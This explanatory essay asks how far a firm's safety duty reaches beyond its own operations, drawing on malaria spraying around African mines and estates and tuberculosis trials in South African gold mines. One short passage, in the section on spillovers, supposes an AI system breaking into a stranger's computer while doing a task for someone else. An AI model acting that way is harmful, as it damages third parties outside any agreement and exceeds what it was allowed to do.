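# How far a firm's responsibility for safety extends beyond its own products and staff

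## What it means to limit a firm's safety duty to its own operations

A firm's safety duty is the set of precautions that law, contract or its own policies require it to take against the harm its activities might do. Most firms limit that duty to what they control: their sites, their staff and the products they sell. This limit is convenient because a firm can inspect its own premises and instruct its own employees, but some hazards extend beyond the firm, such as infectious disease and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model that one company trains can affect people who have never heard of the company.

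The managers of a mine can ventilate the tunnels, prop up the roof, hand out helmets and train the crew. But the miners go home to a town where they may catch malaria or tuberculosis, and some carry the infection back to work. The managers have no authority over the town's drains, clinics or houses, though they could pay a contractor to spray the houses against mosquitoes. Whether they have any duty to do so depends partly on who could be hurt and partly on whether and how the mine contributed to the risk.

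### Staff, users and third parties

A firm's activities can hurt its staff, its customers or users, and third parties, meaning any other people or organisations. At the mine, the miners are staff, the smelter that buys the ore is a customer, and the family living downwind of the waste heap is a third party. Miners can bargain over conditions, and in some countries they have a legal right to refuse dangerous work. The smelter has a contract and can buy elsewhere. The family has no dealings with the mine that would let it ask for anything. Members of the same household can belong to different groups, as when a miner, who is staff, passes tuberculosis to his child, who is a third party.

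The law deals with these groups partly through the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions for a given class of people. Much of the dispute about how far a firm's responsibility extends is about who belongs to that class. A firm is liable in negligence if it causes harm by failing to take reasonable care, while strict liability applies whether or not it took such care. If blasting at the mine throws a stone through a neighbour's roof, she has to show in negligence that the mine owed her a duty, that its blasting crew failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. Under strict liability, she only has to show that the mine's blasting caused the damage.

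Safety statutes differ on whether an employer's duty extends to people it does not employ. The main American provision, *29 USC 654*, requires each employer to provide work and a workplace free from recognised hazards likely to kill or seriously injure "his employees", so neighbours must rely on other law. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* goes further. Under section 3, an employer must run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose people outside its employment, including customers and passers-by, to risks to their health or safety. South Africa's *Mine Health and Safety Act, 1996*, in the version in force from January 1998, also gives mines a separate duty to people who are not employees. A mine must identify the hazards to which they may be exposed and, as far as reasonably practicable, protect those whom its activities may "directly"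 affect.

Even the broader statutes limit the duty by the source of the risk. According to *Scope and application of section 3 HSWA*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the risk must arise from the conduct of the employer's own undertaking. What counts as part of the undertaking depends on the facts of each case. The employer's control over the place and conditions of work is very important but not always decisive. Dust blowing off a mine's waste heap easily meets this test, as would malaria from mosquitoes that breed in pits the mine dug and left to fill with rain. Malaria from a municipal ditch across town is much harder to attribute to the mine's undertaking, even if the mine could have drained the ditch cheaply.

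### Spillovers and public goods

Economists use the broader term spillover, or externality, for a harm or benefit of a firm's activity that falls on third parties and is not reflected in the prices the firm pays or charges. Dust from the mine is a harmful spillover because it leaves the family downwind with coughs and extra laundry, and the mine's accounts include none of that harm. Spraying the town would have a beneficial spillover because the mine would pay the full cost, while most of the benefit would go to people who do not work there. A firm that counts only its own costs and gains will tend to produce too much dust and do too little spraying.

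Mosquito control in a town also comes close to being what economists call a public good. It is non-rivalrous, because protecting one family doesn't reduce the protection available to others, and non-excludable, because the benefit can't be limited to households that pay. Goods with both properties encourage free-riding, so the town may go unsprayed if each employer waits for another to pay.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to AI. A company that spends money on safety bears the full cost, while the benefit spreads to people and firms that paid nothing, so markets may supply too little safety. This argument is theoretical, with no estimate of the size of the shortfall. The parallel is also incomplete, because some of what goes into AI safety, such as computing power and specialist staff, is both rivalrous and excludable.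 Blomquist and colleagues also warn that broad cooperation must not dilute the accountability of the leading developers, who have the most power to act.

A developer is a firm that trains an AI model. A deployer is a firm that uses a model in a product or service, such as a bank's customer helpline. One company can be both. Their users agree to terms of service and can stop using the product. Someone who receives a fraudulent letter that a stranger wrote with a chatbot has agreed to no such terms, and may never learn which model produced it. The same is true of someone whose computer an AI system breaks into while doing a task for somebody else. AI harms spread differently from dust or infection, but these people are in roughly the same position relative to the developer as the family downwind is to the mine.

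### Cause, prevention and self-protection

Arguments about a firm's outside responsibilities often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- Did the firm cause the harm outside, or add to it?
- Can the firm prevent or reduce that harm, whoever caused it?
- Can the firm protect its own people without acting outside?

If a mine's waste dam leaks into a river, the mine has caused the harm and could have prevented it by repairing the dam, but its own miners are safe because they drink from a separate supply. The mine did not cause the malaria from the municipal ditch, but it could reduce it, and doing so may be the only way to keep its miners healthy. If a second company upstream is poisoning the same river, the mine may not have caused the damage and may be unable to stop it, but it can still protect its staff by trucking in water.

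The answers also provide different kinds of reasons to act. Causing a harm is the usual ground of legal liability. Theories of responsibility disagree about whether a firm is also responsible for harms that it could prevent but did not cause. A firm that cannot protect its own workers by acting only on its own site has a reason to act outside it that doesn't depend on outsiders' interests, because its own miners fall sick and it loses their shifts. That reason lasts only as long as the outside work is worth its cost to the firm.

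### Infections that arrive from outside

Whether a firm can protect its people by acting only within its own operations is partly a matter of arithmetic, which researchers have worked out for infectious disease. The central quantity is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people one infected person infects in a given setting. An outbreak can grow if R is above 1, because each round of infections tends to be larger than the last, and dies out if R is below 1.

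People still fall ill before an outbreak dies out. One infection that arrives from outside leads on average to R further cases, those lead to R × R more, and so on. When R is below 1, the sum 1 + R + R² + R³ + … equals 1/(1 − R), which *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives as the mean size of an outbreak.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each infected person in a workplace infects an average of 0.8 others there (R = 0.8), and that staff bring in 30 infections a month from the town. Each of these leads to 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, counting the first, so the firm has 150 cases a month. If the firm improves ventilation and sends sick workers home on full pay, and R falls to 0.4, each infection brought in leads to about 1.7 cases and the monthly total drops to 50. If somebody also halves the number of infections coming in from the town, the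 total drops to 25.

| R inside the workplace | Infections brought in per month | Total cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 | 150 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 30 | 50 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |

The last row shows the most the firm can achieve alone. Even if no worker infected a colleague, 30 a month would still fall ill. Measures inside the workplace account for most of the reduction in illness here because they shrink the outbreak that follows each arrival, but they do not stop infections from arriving.

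The formula assumes that outbreaks are small compared with the workforce, nobody is immune, everyone is equally easy to infect, and both R and the flow of infections from the town hold steady. In a large outbreak, fewer people would be left to infect, so the formula would overstate the total. It also gives an average, and individual outbreaks can be much smaller or larger. In a workplace model by Hamley, Beldi and Sánchez-Taltavull (2024), in *Infectious Disease in the Workplace*, when transmission was low in the town and high at work, outbreaks either stayed small or spread widely through the workforce, with few in between.

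An R near 0.8 is realistic. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* estimates R for measles there between 2014 and 2016 at 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.97. The estimate uses the formula in reverse. If each imported case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases in all, imported cases make up a share 1 − R of the total, and in Iran that share was 21%. VanderWaal, Black and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling transmission dynamics and effectiveness of worker screening programs for SARS-CoV-2*, fitted a model to COVID-19 outbreaks at three American pork plants. They estimated R at the largest plant at 0.81 after the first wave, but the uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.07 means the outbreak could still have been growing.

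National malaria programmes face the same lower limit. In *How absolute is zero?*, Cohen, Moonen and colleagues (2010) calculated that a country which had cut R to 0.25 but still imported 1,000 cases a year could expect more than 300 locally caught cases as well. The United States, with about 1,200 imported cases a year, recorded 63 outbreaks with a total of 156 locally caught cases between 1957 and 2003. Cohen and colleagues conclude that some local transmission is inevitable while infections keep coming in.

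Immunity among a firm's staff can prevent large outbreaks at work, but it does not stop every case. If one infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, that number falls to R × (1 − p) when a share p is immune. It drops below 1 once p exceeds 1 − 1/R. This share is the herd immunity threshold, beyond which a disease can no longer sustain itself and even people without immunity gain some protection. The threshold rises with R, and *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* lists it as 67% at an R of 3, 80% at 5 and 95% at 20. A mine with 2,000 staff in a town of 20,000 could vaccinate all of them and make only a tenth of the town immune. The workforce would be past the threshold, but cases would still appear. VanderWaal and colleagues expected the same at the pork plants, where enough workers might have become immune to rule out another large outbreak,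 while exposure in the community still produced a steady trickle of cases.

The same study estimated how much infection in the surrounding town can affect a plant. The researchers simulated 1,000 workers over 90 days, starting before the virus had reached the plant and with temperature checks as the only screening. With little infection in the community, they expected 18 cases of illness at an R of 2 and 17 at an R of 4. With a lot of infection in the community, they expected 268 and 382. The comparison somewhat overstates the town's influence, because the "high" community rate was about 33 times the "low" one, while R only doubled. The team also had no matching data from the surrounding communities and advised caution about its estimates of their role. Once an outbreak had taken hold in a plant, most further infections happened at work.

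All these calculations treat the flow of infection from the town as unaffected by the firm. That is reasonable for one employer among hundreds in a city, but not where the workforce is about as large as the population around it. *A holistic approach for suppression of COVID-19 spread in workplaces and universities* models infection passing in both directions in small college towns of this kind. Workers who catch a disease on site infect people at home, those people infect others, and some of the infection returns to the site. In such a place, the firm causes some of the 30 arrivals a month.

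## Malaria control around African mines and sugar estates

Several mining and sugar companies in Africa pay to control malaria in towns and villages they do not own, mainly because their workers live there. The practice is about a century old. *The Role of the Private Sector in Supporting Malaria Control* (Jones, Tusting and colleagues, 2020) describes copper mines in Zambia that managed mosquito breeding sites to keep their workers healthy. The mines cut malaria by 50–75% in the first three years. In the 1920s Bolivia required employers in malarial areas to give their workers free quinine, and farms and factories also had to protect dwellings from mosquitoes.

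Mines and estates can also make malaria worse. Pits, road ditches and irrigation channels hold water where mosquitoes breed, and new jobs attract migrants with no immunity.

### Why nets and drugs for staff fell short

*Anopheles* mosquitoes carry the parasite that causes malaria from person to person. After a mosquito bites an infected person, the parasite needs roughly ten days to mature before the mosquito can infect anyone else, and many mosquitoes die before then. Shortening their lives a little can therefore prevent many infections.

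In indoor residual spraying, teams coat the inside walls of houses with an insecticide that stays active for months. The insecticide kills mosquitoes that rest on the walls, or at least shortens their lives. By then a mosquito may already have bitten someone in the house, so much of the benefit goes to whoever it would have bitten next. Spraying therefore works best when neighbouring houses are sprayed too, as *Testing indoor residual spraying coverage targets for malaria control, Bioko, Equatorial Guinea* explains. Spraying does little against mosquitoes that bite and rest outdoors.

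A bed net protects people while they sleep under it, so it does not protect a miner during a night shift. Insecticide-treated nets also kill mosquitoes, but Messenger, Matias and colleagues (2012) note in *Multicentre studies of insecticide-treated durable wall lining in Africa and South-East Asia* that these nets must cover a whole community to suppress transmission and protect people without nets.

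For *Large contractors in Africa*, Braack (2016) telephoned medical representatives of six mining and construction companies working in eight African countries. All six companies offered preventive drugs to staff without immunity, mostly expatriates, but none routinely offered them to local recruits. People who catch malaria repeatedly become partly immune, and the companies feared that the drugs would erode this immunity. They also doubted that workers would take the pills on schedule. Braack thinks the fear about immunity is exaggerated, because immunity seems to survive when parasites are occasionally cleared from the blood. Many local workers carried the parasite without symptoms and passed it to mosquitoes. In seven of the eight countries, the company also ran substantial malaria control in nearby communities.

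Hunt, Fuseini and colleagues (2011) write in *Insecticide resistance in malaria vector mosquitoes at four localities in Ghana* that insecticide fogging, drugs, repellents and nets for workers had clearly not achieved what companies wanted, and that companies were turning to house spraying. The paper gives no figures for this, but four of the researchers worked for mining companies and would have known the practice first-hand.

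### The programme at Obuasi

Obuasi is a gold-mining town in southern Ghana, where about 150,000 people lived in and around the mine. In 2005 the municipality recorded about 11,000 malaria cases a month. According to Messenger and colleagues, the disease affected more than 40% of the employees, contractors and dependants of AngloGold Ashanti, which ran the mine. In 2006 the company began spraying houses, handing out treated nets and killing mosquito larvae in standing water. It also improved treatment, tracked cases and taught residents about malaria. By 2007 reported cases had fallen by 73%, to about 3,000 a month.

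The company's stated aim was to halve malaria among its employees within two years, according to CCM Ghana's *AngloGold Ashanti Malaria Control Ltd (AGA Mal)*, and it spent $1.7 million at first and $1.3 million a year after that. The yearly cost comes to about $9 for each resident of the town. If the programme caused the whole fall in cases, it prevented about 96,000 a year at roughly $14 each. Most of the people it protected did not work for the mine, but the company could hardly have protected its miners by spraying only their houses and leaving their neighbours' houses unsprayed.

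A company recovers some of the cost through fewer lost shifts and lower medical bills. *Fighting malaria in the workplace*, by the non-profit health organisation PATH, reports large returns to companies in Ghana and three other countries. PATH produced the report with a partnership that campaigns for malaria control, so it had an interest in persuading companies to join.

AngloGold Ashanti later won a grant from the Global Fund, an international body that finances work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, to extend its spraying to 40 districts in northern Ghana. These districts are far from Obuasi, so the benefit to miners' health could not have justified the expense. Jones and colleagues also trace Ghana's national spraying programme to the one at Obuasi. The company had trained crews and an organisation that others could pay to use elsewhere.

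### The buffer zone at Maragra

*Vectorial status and insecticide resistance of Anopheles funestus from a sugar estate* (Kloke, Nhamahanga and colleagues, 2011) describes the spraying programme of the Maragra sugar estate, 90 km north of Maputo in Mozambique. The programme began in 2002 and covers everything within 1.6 km (one mile) of the centre of the estate's residential area. Teams spray the factory and every home and office in that circle every four months. The circle includes parts of the surrounding villages, which have about 20,000 inhabitants in all, and spraying is compulsory there too. The estate draws many of its 1,250 to 4,500 workers from these villages.

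The width of such a zone depends mainly on how far mosquitoes fly in search of blood. If the belt of sprayed houses around an estate is wide enough, a mosquito flying in from an unsprayed village will probably enter one of them, rest on a wall and die before it reaches the estate. Kloke and colleagues take the figure of 1.6 km from earlier work, and the Mozal aluminium smelter near Maputo had used it since 1999. The right distance would vary with the mosquito species, the wind, and how close together the houses and breeding pools are.

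Cost also limits how wide the sprayed zone can be, because the area grows with the square of the radius. Doubling the radius from 1.6 km to 3.2 km increases the area from about 8 km² to about 32 km². An estate that counts only its own gains will stop widening the zone when spraying another ring of houses would cost more than the illness it prevents at the centre. Families at the outer edge benefit least, because they accept the same spraying as everyone else in the zone but live next to unsprayed houses.

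In early 2009, Kloke and colleagues searched for mosquito species that can carry malaria. They found none in the sprayed houses. All 528 they caught were outside the zone, where about 6% of the main species carried the parasite. Some people inside the zone still had malaria, and the researchers thought mosquitoes passing through might have infected them. Spraying lowers malaria's reproduction number inside the zone, but infected workers who sleep outside it can still bring parasites in every morning.

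A boundary based on the harm a mine might cause would be much wider. Before the American company Newmont started mining at Ahafo in Ghana, Asante, Zandoh and colleagues (2011), in *Malaria epidemiology in the Ahafo area of Ghana*, surveyed malaria in the surrounding districts. They classed communities within about 25 km as those whose health or livelihoods the mine was likely to affect. A circle with that radius has more than 240 times the area of Maragra's. A company that sprays only as far as its workers' safety requires may leave out most of the people whose risk it has changed.

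### Evidence that the programmes worked

Other companies report falls in malaria like the one at Obuasi. At Tenke Fungurume, a copper and cobalt mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the mine paid for spraying and nets that covered more than 300,000 people by 2016. *School-based malaria prevalence* (Swana, Yav and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 77% of the schoolchildren tested in 2007, before the programme, had parasites in their blood, compared with 34% in surveys from 2009 to 2014. At the Sadiola gold mine in Mali, cases fell by 70% within two years after the mine resumed spraying, according to Jones and colleagues.

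These results compare different periods, and other things changed in between. Wet years bring more mosquitoes. Governments hand out nets, and clinics change how they diagnose fever, which alters the number of reported cases. At Tenke Fungurume, the 2007 figure comes from only four schools. The townships then grew quickly, and since children there had about half as much malaria as those in rural areas, urban growth may explain part of the improvement. Swana and colleagues tested only children who lived inside the sprayed area, and the programme had little effect in some parts of it. At Ahafo, Asante and colleagues included a district without mining for later comparison, but they did their survey before mining began, so it cannot show what later malaria control achieved. People who worked for the companies or their contractors helped write the accounts of Obuasi, Maragra and Tenke Fungurume.

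The best comparison with unsprayed places comes from the Nchalo estate in Malawi, which belongs to Illovo, the sugar group that also owns Maragra. Hoek Spaans, Mkumbwa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of four years of annually repeated indoor residual spraying*, compared monthly case counts from 2015 to 2018 at seven clinics serving sprayed villages with counts at three nearby clinics serving villages the company did not spray. They adjusted for season, weather and the trend over time, and assumed that each spraying protected a house for six months. Full spraying reduced the rate of new cases by half (95% confidence interval 41% to 58%). Without these adjustments the reduction was 62%, so some of the 73% reduction at Obuasi may also have had other causes.

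The Nchalo study was not randomised. The estate's houses were better than those in the villages, and the researchers did not know how many people in either place slept under nets. One comparison clinic was less than a kilometre from the estate, so the study would have understated the benefit if spraying also reduced malaria around that clinic. Dropping the comparison clinics from the analysis made little difference to the estimate.

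Illovo got this result without spraying beyond its own land. More than 13,000 people lived on the estate, and employees' dependants made up about four-fifths of the population its clinics served. A company that houses its workers and their families can reach much of the relevant community on its own property. At Obuasi and Maragra, staff lived among other people, so the spray teams also worked in the town and villages.

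The Lubombo Spatial Development Initiative, run jointly by the governments of South Africa, Swaziland and Mozambique, covered a much larger area. It sprayed Maputo Province, home to both Maragra and Mozal, and parts of the other two countries. It relied mainly on international donors and had no unsprayed comparison area. *Sustaining control* (Maharaj, Moonasar and colleagues, 2016) reports that the share of children in Maputo Province with parasites fell from an average of 70% to 5%. Survey teams tested children in each zone just before spraying started there. Because the zones started in different years, a general decline across the region is a less likely explanation. Cases in South Africa fell by 99%, but that figure is measured from 2000, an epidemic year, and the country also introduced a better drug in the worst-affected province. South Africa had its own reasons to support work in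 Mozambique. According to *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010*, the partners expected it to reduce transmission on the South African side of the border and increase tourism in the region.

### Resistant mosquitoes

Spraying can also harm the neighbours by favouring resistant mosquitoes. Insecticide kills the susceptible ones, and the offspring of the survivors fly to houses whose occupants may depend on the same chemicals. When Hunt and colleagues wrote, pyrethroids were the only class of insecticide approved for bed nets. A mine that sprayed pyrethroids for years could therefore make bed nets less effective for families well beyond its buffer.

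Insecticide resistance was common around the Ghanaian mines. In 2010 a standard dose of permethrin, a pyrethroid, killed only 38.5% of the mosquitoes that Hunt and colleagues collected just outside the area covered by the Obuasi programme. Near Tarkwa, another mining town, deltamethrin killed every mosquito tested in 2000 but only 57% in 2007. Hunt and colleagues think the growing use of treated nets probably contributed, so these figures do not show that company spraying caused the resistance.

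Maragra was similarly vulnerable to other people's decisions. Its insecticide, bendiocarb, killed only about 71% of the mosquitoes of the main malaria-carrying species caught outside the zone. Kloke and colleagues attribute this largely to patchy government spraying and to insecticide that leaked from state stores into homes and farms. In 2009 the national programme replaced bendiocarb and DDT with a pyrethroid, to which the local mosquitoes were already highly resistant. Earlier, findings from a company site had helped the government. A survey at Mozal in 2000 found pyrethroid resistance, and the national programme switched to bendiocarb soon afterwards.

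### When the money stops

Every mine eventually runs out of ore, and the company then has no reason to keep spraying. Jones and colleagues write that companies should plan for this early but often don't. The best record of what can happen when support ends comes from Lubombo, where donors rather than a company withdrew. The initiative ended in 2011, and Mozambique's health ministry could not afford to continue the work. Reported cases in Maputo Province rose 50%, from 128,073 in 2012 to 192,558 in 2014. In Manhiça, the district around Maragra, they rose by a third. Infected travellers also carried malaria back into South Africa and Swaziland.

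People may be more vulnerable to malaria after a spraying programme ends than they were before it began. Braack cites an estimate that half of the immunity protecting people from illness disappears in about five years without exposure. After a decade of successful spraying, adults would have lost much of their immunity and young children would never have acquired any. A company that starts spraying a town, even if it had no duty to do so, may therefore take on a duty to hand the work over properly.

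Company funding has sometimes lasted longer than public funding. Spraying protected 10.5% of Africans at risk of malaria in 2010 but 5.7% in 2015, as funding declined, according to *Impact of indoor residual spraying on malaria parasitaemia in the Bunkpurugu-Yunyoo District*. Malawi's national spraying stopped in 2016–2017, while Illovo, which had sprayed Nchalo since 1990, continued.

### Consent to spraying

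Maragra's compulsory spraying applies to villagers who have no contract with the estate, and the local chief makes sure they comply. Kloke and colleagues credit much of the programme's success to this "captured population". Outside the zone, many homes went unsprayed because government teams often found them locked, or met relatives who by custom would not let them in while the head of the household was away. Each unsprayed house weakens its neighbours' protection, which is a public health argument for compulsion. But a private employer set this rule, partly for its own benefit, and the chief's agreement does not mean that each family consented.

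Messenger and colleagues followed a stricter standard when they tested a wall lining treated with insecticide in two villages in Obuasi municipality, as an alternative to spraying. They obtained written consent from community leaders and the head of each household, and any family could withdraw at any time.

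## Tuberculosis and HIV in South Africa's gold mines

In South Africa's gold mines, tuberculosis spread largely among the miners themselves, and many of them took it home. At the companies that sprayed against malaria, by contrast, the infection mostly reached workers from the surrounding towns. *A Trial of Mass Isoniazid Preventive Therapy for Tuberculosis Control* (Churchyard, Fielding and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 4,000 recorded cases per 100,000 miners in 1999 and about 3,000 in 2008. South Africa as a whole had 800 to 1,200 per 100,000 people in 2011, the highest rate of any country, according to *Tuberculosis Control in South African Gold Mines* (Vynnycky, Sumner and colleagues). The mining companies already X-rayed their workers regularly and treated them free of charge.

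### Why miners had so much tuberculosis

People with active tuberculosis of the lungs cough bacteria into the air, and others breathe them in. Most people who are infected do not fall ill. The bacteria stay dormant, which is called latent infection, but can reactivate years later. Someone with a latent infection can also be infected again by another person. An estimated 89% of the gold miners had latent infections, so anything that weakened their immune systems could make large numbers of them ill.

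HIV, which damages the immune system, was the most important of these causes. About 29% of the miners had it in 2001. In their mathematical model of tuberculosis in the mines, Vynnycky and colleagues assumed that miners infected with tuberculosis fell ill at about 6 times the usual rate if they had untreated HIV, or 17 times once the immune damage was severe.

Drilling through gold-bearing rock also fills the air with silica dust, which harms the lung cells that normally destroy bacteria. Years of exposure cause silicosis, a scarring of the lungs. In the model, silicosis multiplied the risk of tuberculosis by 2.6 in miners without HIV. The effects of silicosis and HIV multiply each other, so a miner with both faces a far higher risk than a miner with only one.

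Living and working conditions helped the bacteria spread. About 59% of the miners surveyed between 2006 and 2009 lived in company hostels, and nearly all had worked underground. Hermans, Grant and colleagues (2016), in *The timing of tuberculosis after isoniazid preventive therapy among gold miners*, found that underground workers developed tuberculosis at 1.75 times the rate of surface workers of similar age and background. The rate was 26% lower among miners who lived outside the hostels than among those inside. About 44% of the workforce came from other countries, mainly Lesotho and Mozambique. Long separations from wives and partners probably helped HIV spread as well.

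Vynnycky and colleagues attributed 60–70% of the miners' tuberculosis to HIV and less than 10% to silicosis. The silicosis figure may be too low, because X-rays miss most of the silicosis that autopsies find, and dust raises the risk of tuberculosis even in miners whose X-rays look normal.

The mines produce the dust themselves, so dust is the risk they can most clearly reduce at its source. Knight, Ehrlich and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in silicosis prevalence and the healthy worker effect among gold miners*, found no significant fall in silicosis over more than 20 years. After adjustment for age, 5.0% of black miners at one large company had silicosis in 1984. Across three companies in 2004–2009, the figure was 5.7% based on one reader's judgements of the X-rays, and 6.2% when the researchers combined these with a second reader's.

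In 2003 the industry aimed to end new cases of silicosis by 2013 among people who started mining from 2008 onwards. Silicosis takes so long to appear that a check in 2013 would have shown little about whether the mines had become less dusty. Knight, Ehrlich and colleagues (2020) found in *Predictors of silicosis and variation in prevalence across mines* that 95.5% of working miners with silicosis had entered the industry at least 15 years earlier. They also found that the prevalence of silicosis ranged from 0.8% to 6.9% across mine shafts. Differences in age, length of service and type of work explained about half of this variation. Differences in how much dust each shaft produced probably explain some of the rest.

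### The Thibela TB trial

Between 2006 and 2011, Churchyard and colleagues ran the Thibela TB trial at three gold-mining companies to test whether treating a mine's whole workforce at about the same time could interrupt the spread of tuberculosis. They grouped the mines into 15 clusters, each made up of one or more shafts and their hostels, with 78,744 miners in all. They randomly assigned eight clusters (40,981 miners) to the programme and seven (37,763 miners) to standard care. Because they randomised whole clusters, they could measure any benefit to miners who did not take the programme's drug but worked beside others who did.

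In the eight programme clusters, staff asked every miner who agreed to take part about symptoms and took a chest X-ray. They tested the sputum of anyone who might have active tuberculosis and referred confirmed cases for treatment. They offered the others nine months of isoniazid, an antibiotic that can stop a latent infection from becoming active, unless there was a medical reason not to. Staff checked the miners for symptoms when they collected their pills each month.

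The initial screening found many people who did not know they were ill. *Eligibility for Isoniazid Preventive Therapy in South African Gold Mines* (Lewis, Fielding and colleagues, 2013) reports that 383 miners had laboratory results pointing to tuberculosis. Only 150 of them had symptoms, and staff had tested the other 233 because of their X-rays.

In the programme clusters, 27,126 miners (about two-thirds) came for screening, and 23,659 started isoniazid. Just over half of those who started collected pills for six months or more. Over the first nine months, an average of only about a third of all the miners in a cluster collected pills each month, ranging from 10% to 65% across clusters.

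The main comparison covered the 12 months after the programme ended. In the table below, a person-year is one person followed for one year, and a ratio below 1 favours the programme. The last three rows compare miners who took isoniazid at least once with miners in the standard-care clusters.

| Measure | Programme | Standard care | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases per 100 person-years, whole workforce | 3.02 | 2.95 | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |
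| Share with tuberculosis at the end of the trial | 2.35% | 2.14% | 0.98 (0.65–1.48) |
| New cases per 100 person-years, first 9 months | 1.10 | 2.91 | 0.42 (0.20–0.88) |
| New cases per 100 person-years, 9 to 18 months | 2.34 | 2.71 | 0.93 (0.53–1.61) |
| New cases per 100 person-years, after 18 months | 2.42 | 2.70 | 0.95 (0.62–1.46) |

The programme had no detectable effect on tuberculosis across the mines as a whole. The confidence interval allows for a reduction of up to 24% in new cases, and Churchyard and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a reduction of 40%. But deaths and the number of people with tuberculosis at the end of the trial did not differ significantly either, so a substantial benefit is unlikely.

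Isoniazid did protect the people who took it. Their rate of tuberculosis was 58% lower during the nine months of treatment, but the difference almost vanished over the next nine. This comparison is weaker than the main one because the researchers planned it afterwards and miners who agreed to take isoniazid may have differed from those who refused. But earlier trials had found similar protection.

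### Why the mines' rates did not fall

Part of the explanation is that if a third of a workforce takes a drug that reduces each person's risk by 58%, total cases fall by about 19% for as long as those workers take it. For a larger or longer-lasting reduction, the programme would have had to cure latent infections or interrupt transmission. Isoniazid does not make people immune, so a mine cannot use it to build herd immunity as it might with a vaccine.

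Hermans and colleagues examined how quickly the protection disappeared. They followed 18,520 employees who had collected isoniazid at least once, 708 of whom developed tuberculosis. The rate was 1.3 cases per 100 person-years during the nine months of intended treatment and 2.3 afterwards. Among those who collected at least six months' supply, the rate was 0.3 while they took the pills and 2.2 after they stopped. Most of the protection was gone within six to twelve months.

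These miners could have fallen ill because isoniazid had failed to clear their old infections, or because they had caught new ones. Hermans and colleagues estimated that new infections would have caused about 1.3 cases per 100 person-years in the first year after treatment. They observed 2.2, so old infections may account for the difference. The estimate is crude because they assumed that a miner had about a 20% chance of infection each year before the programme began. If the true chance was higher, new infections would explain more of the cases. The researchers did not compare the bacteria from each miner's successive infections, which could have helped to distinguish old infections from new ones.

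Vynnycky and colleagues approached the same problem by fitting their model to the trial's results. They used each cluster's recorded staff turnover and pill collection and each company's treatment delays, and assumed that 30% of miners in every cluster had HIV. When they assumed that six months of isoniazid cured every latent infection and prevented new ones while miners took it, the model predicted a 24.5% reduction in recorded cases and fitted the results poorly. The fit improved when they assumed that the drug cured hardly any latent infections in miners with HIV, and the predicted reduction fell to 11%. A second method gave a cure rate of 13.5% in these miners, with a plausible range from under 1% to 66%. The evidence for a low cure rate is fairly good, but the exact rate is very uncertain. The trial provided too little information to estimate the rate for miners without HIV.

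Better delivery would not have changed the result much. Vynnycky and colleagues estimated that if every cluster had matched the best levels of participation, screening and prompt treatment, new cases would have fallen by another 10–13%, and only temporarily. In the trial, the cluster with the best participation had a modest, temporary reduction.

According to the model, even a three-month drug course that cured every latent infection would have reduced tuberculosis only temporarily, because new employees brought infections with them. During the trial, 9,566 people joined the eight programme clusters and 8,676 left. Many recruits probably came from other mines, where they were as likely to have caught tuberculosis as the people they replaced.

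The mines could still do a lot through their own clinics. Between a quarter and two-fifths of miners with the most infectious form of tuberculosis dropped out of care between diagnosis and treatment. Vynnycky and colleagues predicted that the mines could reduce new cases by 70–75% over about ten years by combining faster treatment, a more sensitive test, HIV drugs for 80% of miners with HIV, and continuous isoniazid for miners taking those drugs. No trial has tested this combination in the mines, and the prediction depends on reaching nearly everyone who needs treatment. But it suggests that the failure of one mass course of isoniazid is poor evidence of what a company could achieve on its own site.

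### The household trial in Alaska

An earlier trial had given the researchers reason to expect better results. In the late 1950s, tuberculosis was so common around Bethel, Alaska, that almost everyone had been in contact with it. Whole households there took either isoniazid or a placebo for a year. Over six years, 1.90% of people in the isoniazid households developed tuberculosis, compared with 4.67% in the placebo households (Dowdy, Grant and colleagues, 2017, *Designing and Evaluating Interventions to Halt the Transmission of Tuberculosis*).

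Tuberculosis was also falling rapidly in the placebo households. Health workers had X-rayed most people of school age and older before the trial and sent those with active disease to sanatoria. Over ten years, the yearly risk of infection for children fell from 24.6% to 1.1%. People who finished their isoniazid therefore had fewer and fewer infectious neighbours, while miners returned to the same crowded shafts and hostels. Alaska also had no HIV epidemic to reactivate old infections.

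The two trials also measured different things. In Alaska, treated and untreated households belonged to the same communities and could infect each other, so the comparison mainly shows how well the drug protected the households that took it. Thibela tested whether mass treatment would lower the tuberculosis rate across an entire mine. The results are therefore compatible, even though isoniazid protected treated households in Alaska and did not lower the rate across the mines.

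Similar trials in Greenland and Tunisia reported no benefit, which the researchers blamed on low doses or missed pills. A later analysis of the Greenland data found about a third fewer cases among people who took isoniazid. The Alaskan result was encouraging, but it was unusually good even among trials done before HIV.

The household approach would not have worked in Thibela because many miners' families lived far from the mines. Dowdy and colleagues write that including them was logistically impossible. By contrast, the companies that sprayed houses against malaria could reach their workers' homes by truck.

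### Infection in other communities

Many miners who fall ill leave the mines, so a count of sick employees misses a large part of the harm. In the 2015 paper, Knight and colleagues tracked 11,529 miners for about two and a half years. Those with signs of past or present tuberculosis left their jobs at 1.71 times the rate of miners with neither tuberculosis nor silicosis, and those with silicosis alone left at 1.54 times that rate. Company records did not always give the reason for leaving. Earlier surveys of former miners in Botswana, Lesotho and the Transkei region of South Africa had found silicosis in 22–36% of them, a far higher share than among miners still at work.

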